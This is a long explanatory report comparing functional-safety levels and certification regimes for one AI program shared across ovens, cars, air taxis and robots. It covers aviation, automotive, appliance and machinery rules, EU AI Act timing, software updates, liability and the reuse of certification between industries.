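The standard uses a table to convert the ratings into a level, which is equivalent to adding them. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, the manufacturer needs only its ordinary quality management. The headlights score 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, so they need ASIL B. Of the 36 possible combinations, one leads to ASIL D and half lead to no ASIL. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists unintended airbag deployment and some kinds of unwanted braking, acceleration and steering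 as examples of ASIL D. The loss of a front or rear camera is ASIL B, and the loss of the rear lights on both sides is ASIL A.

ISO 26262 also limits random hardware failures. Hardware must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours for ASIL D, and fewer than one per 10 million hours for ASIL B and C. These limits apply to faults such as broken chips and wires, so the hardware could meet all of them while running a neural network that misreads a traffic light.

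### Industrial machines and household appliances

Many factories and process plants follow IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. It has four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. As *Bringing Rust to Safety-Critical Systems in Space* (2024) explains, a safety function's level sets a maximum probability of dangerous failure and a minimum share of failures that must be safe.

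IEC 61508 measures that probability in two ways, so two SIL 4 functions can have targets in different units. For a function that works continuously or is needed often, such as a light curtain that stops a press when a hand comes near, the measure is dangerous failures per hour. For a function that is rarely needed, such as a valve that releases excess pressure, the measure is the chance that it fails when called on. For these rarely needed functions, SIL 4 means between one failure in 10,000 calls and one in 100,000.

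Household appliances have a simpler scheme, which classifies the software in their controls as A, B or C and sets no numerical failure target for any class. The main standards are IEC 60730, for automatic controls, and IEC 60335, for whole appliances. Safety does not depend on class A software, which might run a clock or suggest a recipe. Class B software prevents unsafe operation, for example by cutting the power to an overheating element, and class C software prevents special hazards such as a gas explosion. The testing company Intertek (2026) says the detailed requirements for electronic controls apply when a product relies on them to prevent fire, electric shock, injury or explosion.

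An oven program's class therefore depends on the oven's other safety devices. An older edition of the appliance standard (IEC, 2001) required class C wherever a failure of the software alone would cause a hazard. If a separate cut-out disconnects the heating element at a fixed temperature, the program that recognises the food can fail without starting a fire. Network connections have since added another way for an oven to fail, and a later edition (IEC, 2020) includes requirements to prevent unauthorised access and limit the effects of transmission failures. These requirements matter to anyone who controls an oven through a remote AI agent.

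| Machines | Levels, most lenient to strictest | What determines the level | Numerical targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air taxis with paying passengers | E, D, C, B, A | Severity of the worst effect | Per flight hour, for each failure condition: D 10⁻³, C 10⁻⁵, B 10⁻⁷, A 10⁻⁹ |
| Cars (ISO 26262) | ASIL A, B, C, D | Severity, exposure and controllability | Per hour, random hardware failures only: B and C below 10⁻⁷, D below 10⁻⁸; none for A |
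| Industrial systems (IEC 61508) | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | How much the safety function must reduce the risk | Dangerous failures per hour in frequent or continuous use: SIL 1 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, SIL 2 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, SIL 3 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷, SIL 4 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Household controls (IEC 60730 and IEC 60335) | Class A, B, C | Whether safety depends on the software, and for which hazard | None |

### Why one level does not convert into another

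Many engineers have tried to match these scales. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) places ASIL D next to SIL 3 and aviation's level B, at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. But the hardware limit for ASIL D is below 10⁻⁸, within the range for SIL 4. Engineers who prefer the comparison with SIL 3 compare designs rather than failure rates. They argue that SIL 4 requires redundant hardware, whereas a car can reach ASIL D without it.

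The best-known comparison is *Criticality categories across safety standards in different domains* (Blanquart, Astruc and colleagues, 2012). It covers cars, aviation, space, railways, nuclear power and industrial automation, but not household appliances. All six industries have a concept of criticality that combines the severity of a failure's consequences with their likelihood. A related paper, *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels* (Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues, 2012), explains that each degree of severity has a maximum acceptable probability. Together, these maximums form a line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. *Towards a Cross-domain Software Safety Assurance Process for Embedded Systems* (Zeller, Höfig and Rothfelder, 2021), citing the comparison, reports that the industries draw this line in different places because they define severity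 and likelihood differently.

A failure that could kill one person is catastrophic in a commercial air taxi, so the function starts at level A. In a car, the same failure has the highest severity, S3, but if the dangerous situation is very rare and almost any driver could cope with it, the scores add up to 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 and the hazard gets no ASIL. If the situation is common and hardly any driver could cope, the hazard gets ASIL D. Level A therefore can't be converted into an ASIL without information about how often the car is in that situation and who is driving.

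Quéré and Baufreton note that the car industry assigns levels to individual safety requirements, so one control unit can contain software of several levels, while the other industries they studied grade the unit's software as a whole. A car maker can put ungraded entertainment software beside ASIL D braking software if it isolates the two. It can't easily do this inside a single neural network, where recognising a pedestrian and recognising a billboard use many of the same weights, so the whole network would need the level of its most critical task.

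Even the strictest levels require different work. The railway standard strongly recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of software, at its highest level, while the aviation standard does not recommend them even at level A. *A cross-domain comparison of software development assurance standards* (Machrouh, Blanquart and colleagues, 2012) offered only tentative equivalences between the industries' software levels. Five years later, Quéré and Baufreton still listed as an open question whether level A gives the same confidence as SIL 4 or ASIL D.

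### Two seconds without perception

Suppose that for two seconds the shared program's camera still works but the network's description of the scene is useless, perhaps because of steam or low sun. The program repeats its last command until it can interpret the picture again.

A two-second outage has almost no effect on an oven. An oven that heats from 20 to 200 degrees in ten minutes warms by 0.3 degrees a second, so two seconds add 0.6 degrees. If the outage continues, a timer can switch off the heating elements. This puts the oven in its safe state within a fraction of a second, although it stays hot for a while and a tray that is already on fire may keep burning. The food-recognition software can be class A if the oven has an independent cut-out, but it needs class B or C if the manufacturer relies on the program to notice overheating instead.

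The car is in more danger. If the outage begins where a straight road enters a bend with a radius of 500 metres, and the car keeps going straight at 100 km/h, it ends up about three metres from where it should be. That could put it in the next lane or on the verge. Its usual safe state is to stand still, preferably away from traffic, but even braking fairly hard, at 5 metres per second squared, it needs more than five seconds and 77 metres to stop, and something has to steer it in the meantime.

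The required level depends on whether an attentive driver is at the wheel. A crash at this speed can kill (S3), and driving on fast roads is common (E4). If an attentive driver has their hands on the wheel, the controllability might be C1 or C2, which leads to ASIL B or C. In a robotaxi with the same weights, camera and outage but nobody at the wheel, it is C3, which leads to ASIL D. These levels apply only if a malfunction caused the outage. If the hardware and software worked as designed and the network could not handle the sun, the case falls under the safety of the intended functionality, for which the industry has no equivalent set of levels.

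For the air taxi, the consequence depends on what the program controls and on the phase of flight. During a two-second outage while cruising at 200 km/h, the aircraft covers 111 metres. If the program only chooses the route, and separate flight software keeps the aircraft level with gyroscopes, the outage is probably a minor condition that requires level D. Just above a landing pad, the same outage could be fatal. If the program also supplies the value for the aircraft's tilt, and the last value was wrong by 10 degrees, the aircraft accelerates sideways at about 1.7 metres per second squared. After two seconds it is 3.5 metres off course and moving sideways at 12 km/h, close to the ground and perhaps to people. This condition is catastrophic, so the function needs level A and the probability of the failure must not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

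The air taxi cannot switch off or pull over. EASA requires a Category Enhanced aircraft to be able to continue flying and land safely after a failure, while a Category Basic aircraft needs only to be able to make a controlled emergency landing. Some aircraft carry a parachute for the whole airframe, but it needs height to open and can bring the aircraft down on a road. EASA allows a manufacturer to rely on a pilot taking over if the pilot has enough time and needs no exceptional skill, but two seconds above a landing pad is hardly enough time. Other sensors and software therefore have to keep the aircraft flying from the moment the outage starts. The rule against catastrophic single failures would require this backup even if the outage were extremely rare.

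A safe state also makes a machine cheaper to protect. Quéré and Baufreton observe that when a machine can reach one, engineers can separate its safety system from its control system. The oven's cut-out can work independently of the cooking controls because disconnecting the element is nearly always safe, but a backup for the air taxi has to be able to fly it. Switching off isn't harmless for every household appliance either, since food slowly spoils in a freezer that switches itself off.

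### Mild faults in large fleets

An oven is much less dangerous per hour than an air taxi, but the world has far more ovens. To show how much this can matter, the following calculation uses invented figures and assumes that the shared program runs in 300 million ovens and 10 million cars, each used for an hour a day, and in 1,000 air taxis, each flying 2,000 hours a year. Each air taxi has a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each with a probability of one in a billion per hour, which together give one crash in 10 million flight hours.

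| | Ovens | Cars | Air taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of use per year, whole fleet | 110 billion | 3.65 billion | 2 million |
| Dangerous failures per hour | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Dangerous failures per year | 11,000 | 37 | 0.2 |
| Average deaths per failure | 0.001 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Deaths per year | 11 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Deaths per billion hours of use | 0.1 | 1 | 400 |

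An hour in the air taxi is 4,000 times as dangerous as an hour with the oven on, yet the ovens cause about 14 times as many deaths a year. This result assumes that one oven failure in 1,000 is fatal. If it were one in 100,000, the ovens would cause about one death every nine years. Testing a few thousand ovens probably wouldn't show a manufacturer which rate is right, because so few of them would fail dangerously.

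It is reasonable to count either the risk per flight or the total number of deaths. A passenger cares about the risk of the flight, however small the fleet. A public authority also has reason to care about total deaths. Aviation rules take some account of the number of aircraft, since the FAA defines an extremely improbable failure as one not expected during the entire life of all aeroplanes of a given type. EASA went further for air taxis by lowering the threshold for a catastrophic failure to one death. The software classes for household controls do not change with the number of appliances sold.

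Aviation's own target may also be too weak for a large fleet. If 10,000 air taxis each fly 2,000 hours a year for 20 years, they fly 400 million hours in total. A failure condition with a probability of one in a billion per hour would then be expected to occur 0.4 times, so it may not count as a failure that nobody expects. A hundred such conditions would cause about 40 crashes.

### Could manufacturers build everything to the strictest level?

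Since the levels don't convert, a manufacturer might try to avoid the problem by developing the shared program to aviation's level A and using it everywhere. This would extend a normal practice within a single aircraft, where software that serves several functions takes the level of the most critical one. If the air taxi requires level A, the program in the oven would be better than it needs to be.

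Developing software to level A is expensive, although public figures are hard to find. Quéré and Baufreton rank the levels by effort but give no numbers. They say levels A and B take about the same effort, level C much less, and level D much less again. A manufacturer that already needs level B would therefore pay little extra for level A, but one that needs only level D would pay a great deal more. A manufacturer can spread that cost over a large fleet. If level A added $500 million to the development of a program for 300 million ovens, it would add less than $2 to each.

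Hardware costs do not shrink in this way. If every oven needed an aircraft-style backup, with a second computer and camera at $100 per oven, the total would be $30 billion. The backup would mostly protect a function the oven can safely lose, and a cheap thermal cut-out already deals with overheating. Updates would also become expensive. The 2001 IEC appliance standard required engineers to re-evaluate modified software only if the change could affect the tests of the protective circuits. With a shared program, improving the oven's recognition of roast potatoes would also change the air taxi's weights, so the manufacturer would have to repeat the level A work or let the two programs diverge.

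Money would not solve the whole problem, because engineers have no established way to develop a large learned component to level A. Even if they did, the level would describe how rigorously they had checked the program against its requirements, which come from the hazards of a particular machine. According to Quéré and Baufreton, most software safety standards specify activities, such as reviewing requirements and reaching a certain test coverage, that are only indirectly related to the safety of the whole system. Engineers could complete all these activities perfectly for an air taxi without checking whether the program can tell a plastic tray from a ceramic one.

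Some requirements conflict. An unwanted loss of power is one of the worst failures for the air taxi, so engineers might reasonably require the program to keep the rotors turning at their last commanded speed whenever perception fails. They could rightly verify this behaviour to level A. In an oven, the same rule would keep the grill at full power for as long as smoke covered the camera.

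## What must AI pass before it may control each kind of machine?

An air taxi company has to convince a public authority that its aircraft is safe before it can carry a paying passenger. The maker of an electric oven can usually test the oven, sign a declaration that it meets the rules, and start selling it without outside approval. A company that wanted to use one program in both machines, and in a car and a robot, would go through a different procedure for each.

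| Machine | Who decides before sale in the EU | Who decides before sale in the US | Who decides about a software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air taxi | EASA | FAA | The authority, for any major change to the design |
| Car | A national approval authority | The manufacturer | EU: the authority, if the update affects the approval. US: the manufacturer |
| Electric oven | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, usually with a private testing laboratory | The manufacturer |
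| Mobile or humanoid robot | The manufacturer, or an independent body for some safety functions that use machine learning | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, or whoever makes a substantial change |

The EU also has a general AI law, the AI Act of 2024, which sets requirements for "high-risk" systems on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. For some products, including toys, lifts and gas appliances, these requirements apply directly. For others, including cars and aircraft, they take effect only when the EU writes them into the rules for that kind of product. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved machinery from the first group to the second. It also postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028, because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. So as of December 2026,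 no manufacturer of these machines has to meet them.

### Why a trained network does not fit the usual checks

Aviation has the most thorough method for checking software. Engineers trace each requirement to code and tests, and they also measure *coverage*, the share of the code that the tests run. If no test runs a line, either a test is missing or the line serves no requirement and should be removed.

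Neither check works for a runway detector that learned from pictures. Nobody can trace its weights to requirements, and Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that coverage is also uninformative. Every picture goes through the same long series of multiplications and additions, so a team can reach 100% coverage with a single test and still know almost nothing about how well the detector works in fog.

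EASA's substitute is *learning assurance*, planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process. The team first defines the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the network is meant to work. For a runway detector, these might be daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres and a paved runway. The team then works out what the data must cover, checks the labels, and keeps the training pictures separate from the test pictures. After training, the team freezes the weights and measures the network's performance on the test pictures. Finally, the team converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer and shows that it performs no worse after the conversion. The code that runs the network still goes through the conventional process.

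This gives engineers a different trail to follow, from a requirement to the data that represent it, and from the data to one particular version of the weights. The resulting evidence is statistical. EASA wants applicants to quantify how well the network will *generalise*, meaning how well it will perform on new inputs. If the detector makes 50 errors on 10,000 independent test pictures, its makers can be 99% confident that the true error rate is below about 0.7%, but only for pictures taken under the same conditions. Ten thousand frames from one landing would be much weaker evidence because they aren't independent: neighbouring frames look almost the same.

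Learning assurance does not fully replace coverage analysis. Reviewers can find and remove a function that nobody asked for in ordinary code, but they cannot reliably do this by reading a network's weights. The network may therefore respond to some pictures in ways that are not covered by any requirement or revealed by any test.

### Aircraft

EASA and the FAA certify the design of the whole aircraft, which usually takes years. The company and the authority agree which rules apply and how the company will show it meets each one. The company then provides analyses and the results of ground and flight tests. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a type certificate for the design. Each aircraft built to that design also needs its own certificate of airworthiness.

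EASA is still writing its rules for AI. In November 2025 it proposed specifications on "AI trustworthiness", intended to bring the AI Act's high-risk requirements into aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Until the rules are final, EASA can set special conditions for each application.

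Applicants can already see roughly what EASA will want to know. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested asking how the applicant chose and labelled its data, whether the tests covered abnormal and rare conditions, and how anyone would notice if the system got worse in service. It also suggested asking whether the human's planned role is realistic, since putting a person "in the loop" is not enough on its own. For example, it would be unrealistic to give a pilot two seconds to correct an error above a landing pad.

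The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a strategy, not a set of requirements. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency prefers to use existing procedures wherever they are adequate and to begin with functions that can do little harm.

In one such project, Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, used a network to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The function is level D, because a bad recommendation would have only minor effects and the pilot can ignore it. Collins submitted a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and agreed with the FAA on how to show compliance. This was a useful precedent but a fairly easy case, because the older algorithm presumably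 gives the right answer for any input, so engineers can check the network against it as often as they like. A network that interprets pictures of a landing pad is harder to check, because nobody has an algorithm that gives the right answer for every picture.

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is trying to give both authorities a common method. According to their slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition of the standard covers only networks that learned from labelled examples and do not change in service. It applies only up to level C, so engineers cannot use it for a function that the safety analysis assigns to level A or B. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a target of 31 December 2026.

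Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. The FAA would prefer requirements for measurable properties, such as the network's expected error, how far its output moves when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover every valid input. Both approaches have merit, because a careful process can still produce a bad network and testing can't cover every picture a camera might take. But a manufacturer that has to satisfy both authorities may have to prepare two sets of evidence.

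EASA's position on critical functions was as cautious as the committee's when Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025. It would initially accept no learned component at level A or B, and at other levels only components that had learned from labelled examples before deployment. It also would not lower the level because the network was a small part of a larger system. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft concept paper that also explores reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, and advanced automation with no person present. The draft is guidance for discussion, and EASA has not yet turned it into rules. An American government report from the same month, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

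An air taxi company could therefore plausibly get the shared program approved to suggest routes to a pilot, but it has no established way to get the program approved to control the landing, which is a level A function.

Updates would also be slow. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, even a change to the computer that runs the network requires an analysis of which assurance work the company must repeat. New weights are a bigger change, because further training can alter all of them. If the cars' records show that the program has trouble in low sun, the carmaker might send out corrected weights within days, but the air taxis could not use them until they were approved. The company would then have two versions of the program in service, possibly for months.

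### Cars

Carmakers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and they need no federal approval before selling them. The standards cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but none of them tests whether a program drives well. Some states partly address this with their own rules. California, for example, requires permits for driverless cars.

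Federal regulators act mainly after a car is sold. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects crash reports, investigates defects and can order a recall, which for software may mean only an update. After one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change how they behave after a collision. Manufacturers can also update driving software without prior approval, as long as the car still meets the standards.

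In the EU, a national authority has to approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. Many of the technical requirements come from a United Nations forum. EU law either makes them mandatory or accepts them as alternatives to its own (European Commission, 2025). Countries that apply the same UN regulation accept one another's approvals under it.

The forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations to work for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. UN News (2026) expected the new regulation to enter into force in about a month, but countries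 normally have six months to object to a regulation of this kind, so it may not take effect until early 2027.

The regulation requires the manufacturer to show that it has a safety management system, present a safety case for the driving system, and monitor the vehicles in service. It does not set a driving test with a pass mark. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the regulation said the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict test methods. This makes sense for a learned component, because engineers could train a network to do well on any fixed list of test scenarios without making it a good driver. The disadvantage is that much depends on the assessor. Two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same safety case, and an authority with few AI specialists may miss a weak argument.

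The forum adopted a parallel text for countries that do not use its approval system, including the United States. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the text as requiring manufacturers to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, notes that it also centres on a safety case and sets no single measure of performance. The text would bind American carmakers only if the United States put it into its own rules.

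Neither text covers driver assistance (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). If XPENG installed the same weights in a robotaxi and in a car with an attentive driver, the two vehicles would need to meet different rules in Europe.

Carmakers have to look elsewhere for detailed advice on the network itself. In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification on AI in road vehicles that extends the car industry's existing standards on malfunctions and on the safety of the intended functionality. A team following it derives safety requirements for the AI component, manages its data through a documented life cycle, looks for the causes of wrong outputs, and builds an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A carmaker can use this work in the safety case that the UN regulation requires.

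The European procedure for updates falls between the aircraft and American procedures. A separate UN regulation requires the manufacturer to have an audited system for managing updates. If an update could affect something the authority approved, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before sending it to cars. For other updates, the manufacturer only needs to keep records.

### Ovens and other appliances

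The maker of an electric oven sold in the EU assesses the product itself, normally by following the European versions of the IEC appliance standards, and attaches the CE mark. For a gas oven, an independent body has to examine the design first. National authorities can test ovens already in the shops and order a recall. The United States has no federal approval process for ovens. Manufacturers generally pay a private laboratory to test them, because retailers expect it and local electrical codes call for it, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can act if an oven turns out to be dangerous.

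The AI Act will probably change little for electric ovens. An AI system in a product is high-risk only if it is a *safety component* and the product needs an independent assessment under one of the laws on the direct list. That list doesn't include the law on electrical equipment. It does include the law on radio equipment, which covers ovens with WiFi, but manufacturers can usually assess such products themselves.

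By contrast, if a gas oven's program monitors the flame and shuts off the gas when the flame goes out, it is a safety component in a product that needs an independent examination, so the high-risk requirements would apply from August 2028. A program that only recognises food is harder to classify. Under the July 2026 amendment, AI meant purely for convenience or better performance does not fulfil a safety function, but a safety component also includes any part whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people or property. A program that mistakes a plastic tray for a ceramic dish can start a fire, and it is unclear whether that mistake counts as a failure. Engineers face the same question of wording with any learned component, and here the answer could decide which law applies.

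For most ovens, then, nobody outside the company examines the network. As long as an independent thermal cut-out keeps the program in class A, the manufacturer could install almost any network, even a very large one. This is a sensible way to regulate ovens, but it means an oven's CE mark provides evidence about the cut-out and the wiring but almost none about the program.

The manufacturer can also send new weights to its ovens overnight. Such updates complicate matters for high-risk products, because the amendment lets companies keep selling a model that was on the market before August 2028, provided that its design does not change significantly. A company that retrains its network every month could quickly lose this exemption, though it is not clear how much retraining would count as a significant change.

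### Mobile and humanoid robots

EU machinery rules cover robots. The current directive dates from 2006, and a new Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* says that the delay to the AI Act has not changed this date.

Under the new regulation, manufacturers can still assess most machines themselves. They need an independent body if a safety function uses machine learning and has "self-evolving behaviour". The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* identifies this phrase as central to the new rules. The phrase could cover only machines that keep learning after sale, or any machine whose behaviour came from training. On the narrower reading, the maker of a humanoid robot with frozen weights could approve its collision avoidance without an independent body.

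The regulation also requires that a self-evolving control system never take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. Its makers must be able to correct it at any time, and it must record data about its safety decisions. A warehouse robot that carries boxes between two points has an obvious task and movement space. These limits are harder to set for a general-purpose humanoid, because its selling point is that nobody has to define its tasks in advance. The manufacturer could define the task very broadly, but would then have to assess the risks of everything the definition allows.

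Machinery normally has an emergency stop that cuts the power, but a two-legged humanoid robot falls over without power, perhaps onto a child. ISO has been preparing a standard for robots that have to balance actively. It is also slightly uncertain which law applies to robots in homes, because the Machinery Regulation excludes most electrical household appliances and a manufacturer might argue that its domestic robot is one.

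The AI Act's requirements will reach robots through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to add them through further legislation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until then, the general safety requirements for machinery will be in force, possibly without the detailed ones for high-risk AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the standards under the Machinery Regulation do not yet address AI. In the meantime, manufacturers may use any existing standards written for the AI Act.

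Trade unions opposed this arrangement. industriAll Europe, which represents industrial workers, argues that machinery has lost the strongest and most uniform protection that the Act offers. But the amendment obliges the Commission to keep the level of protection consistent with the Act, and it lists the articles whose requirements must carry over, including those on quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. If the Commission does this fully and on time, robot makers will face much the same requirements under the new legislation. The unions' concern is more convincing for the period before August 2028, or for longer if that legislation is late.

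The United States has no approval procedure for robots. Employers are responsible for safety at work and usually expect suppliers to follow the industry's robot standards. Home robots come under the same consumer product rules as ovens.

Engineers who build safety functions for machinery can also use ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, no adequate methods are known. The report also distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions from AI that only helps during development or has no effect on safety. A large neural network that uses camera images to decide when to stop a robot arm would be class II at best. The report contains no binding requirements, but a planned successor, ISO/IEC TS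 22440, is meant to include them.

### Large general models and learning in service

Almost all the aviation guidance rules out learning in service. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which has fixed weights, from "learning" AI, and will begin with learned AI. The draft from SAE International and EUROCAE has the same restriction. A company can still collect data from its fleet, retrain the network and release a new version with frozen weights, but an individual aircraft cannot adjust its own weights in service, because it would then be flying with a program that nobody had tested.

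Large general models are a harder case. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the November 2025 proposal leaves generative AI and reinforcement learning for later. Many robot models use one or both. Even a model that learned only from labelled examples would have trouble meeting the data requirements. Learning assurance requires a team to choose data for the intended operating conditions, check them and document where they came from. A vision-language-action model usually starts from a base model trained on billions of pictures and texts from the internet, which nobody selected to represent conditions at landing pads. The air taxi company may not have access to a list of those training data.

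EU product law does not exclude such models. The July 2026 amendment introduces codes that describe what an independent assessment body is competent to examine. One code is for AI that processes images and video, another is for AI that learns from its environment, and a third is for generative AI and systems based on general-purpose models. A body needs to be competent in both the technology and the kind of product, so an expert on gas ovens would also have to show competence in general-purpose models before assessing one in a gas oven. These codes apply to products on the AI Act's direct list, so they do not determine who should examine the same model in a car or an aircraft.

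### Who is responsible when several companies are involved

Suppose one company trains the shared program, another builds it into an oven, and a kitchen fitter installs the oven. The program then mistakes a plastic tray for a ceramic dish, and the kitchen burns down. The oven maker was responsible for showing, before the sale, that the oven met the rules. For a car or an aircraft, that duty would fall on the company that applied for the approval. The FAA insists that people remain accountable in every case. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of the FAA's principles is that designers and developers cannot pass responsibility to the AI.

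To do its part, the oven maker needs information from the program's supplier. For high-risk AI, the AI Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on information and technical access, and the July 2026 amendment allows authorities to fine companies that neglect this. But this requirement applies directly only to products on the direct list. The Commission also doesn't have to carry it over into the rules for machinery, so a robot maker may have to rely on its bargaining power to find out what its supplier trained the model on.

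The EU's new Product Liability Directive separately covers compensation after the fire. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. The kitchen's owner can claim from the oven maker. If the program itself was defective, the owner can also claim from its supplier, and each company is liable for the full amount. The companies can then work out how to divide it between themselves.

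The supplier has a defence if the fault lay in the oven's design or in the oven maker's instructions. For example, if the supplier delivered the program for use with a heat-resistant camera and the oven maker fitted a cheaper one that clouded over, the supplier might escape liability, but the oven maker would not. Free software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds it into an oven is still responsible for the oven.

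Software updates extend this responsibility. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. They lose that defence if the defect came from an update under their control, or from their failure to provide an update needed for safety. A company that sends new weights to its ovens therefore remains responsible for any defects those weights introduce.

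The owner would find it very hard to prove that a network with billions of weights was defective. The directive allows a court to order the companies to disclose evidence. The court can also presume the product was defective if they refuse, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

The installer is usually not liable under the directive, because installing an oven does not make someone its manufacturer. If the installer blocked a vent or disconnected the cut-out, the owner would have to show fault under national law. But an installer who substantially modifies the product, for instance by loading different model weights that the manufacturer never approved, takes on a manufacturer's liability for the modified part. This matters most for industrial robots, where a specialist firm often combines an arm, a gripper and a control program from three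 suppliers. That firm is generally the manufacturer of the resulting machine, even if it made none of the parts.

In the United States, liability depends mainly on state law. Courts also hold manufacturers strictly liable for many defective products, but they have disagreed about whether software on its own is a product. A component supplier is generally liable if the component was defective or if the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into the final machine. A model supplier that adapts its weights to each customer's oven, car or air taxi would find it hard to deny taking part.

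## Can approval in one industry be reused in another?

A company that supplies the shared program to an oven maker, a carmaker and an air taxi company can't get it approved once for all three, or even once for a single industry. Ruiz López, in *A Harmonized Compositional Assurance Approach for Safety-Critical Systems*, points out that components are hard to assess on their own because certification applies to the whole system. A supplier can only hope to reuse some of the evidence. Europe's Rail's *Summary of findings and recommendations from study on modular certification and homologation* (2026) distinguishes a certificate, which is a document that may result from an assessment, from an authorisation, which is a formal permission often based on certificates. A component's certificate can be reused from one project to the next, but each new kind of machine still needs its own authorisation.

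### Reuse within one industry

In the car industry, ISO 26262 allows a supplier to develop a *safety element out of context*, a component designed before anyone knows which car it will go into. Typical examples are microcontrollers and the software that handles messages between a car's computers. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, explains that the supplier has to assume the component's safety requirements and surroundings. A supplier of software that reports the car's speed might assume that the speed has to be correct to ASIL D and that the processor detects memory errors. It develops the software based on these assumptions and lists them in a safety manual.

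The carmaker then compares the assumed requirements with those from its own hazard analysis, and checks that every assumption about the surroundings is true of its car. If the processor doesn't detect memory errors, the carmaker has to add a safety measure or choose a different component. The supplier's ASIL applies only if the car meets the supplier's assumptions. ZVEI warns that customers can easily overlook the checks that the manual leaves to them.

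Aviation already has a similar scheme. Under the FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), the developer of a component states whether its evidence should earn full, partial or no credit for each objective of the aviation software standard, DO-178. If an objective has full credit, the next company to use the component only has to show that the developer's assumptions still hold, for example that it uses the same compiler with the same settings. But the FAA warns that a component is unlikely to meet every objective by itself. The next company normally has to test it with the rest of the software and on the actual hardware, check its timing and memory use, and trace its requirements to those of the aircraft, which the developer could not have known.

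The FAA accepts a component only as part of a real project, and it stresses in its acceptance letter that acceptance is not approval for any other project. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) describes an early example, a module that compresses speech for aircraft radios. The FAA accepted it at level C after certifying a radio that contained it on a Delta Air Lines Boeing 737. The module would still need some requalification on different hardware, even though compressing speech is the same job in any aircraft.

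Many aircraft now run several functions on shared computers, an arrangement called *integrated modular avionics*. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013) divides acceptance into four stages: the individual module, the application that runs on it, the complete system, and its installation in the aircraft. A company can reuse acceptance from the first two stages but never from the last two. Accepted software can be reused only on the same hardware and in the same way, and a processor from the same family does not automatically count as the same hardware. Tests of physical conditions have similar limits. For example, a computer that passed vibration tests for an aeroplane may need new ones for a helicopter.

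Any change to the component also invalidates its letter, so a supplier that retrained the shared program monthly would need a new letter every month, even if all its customers were aircraft makers.

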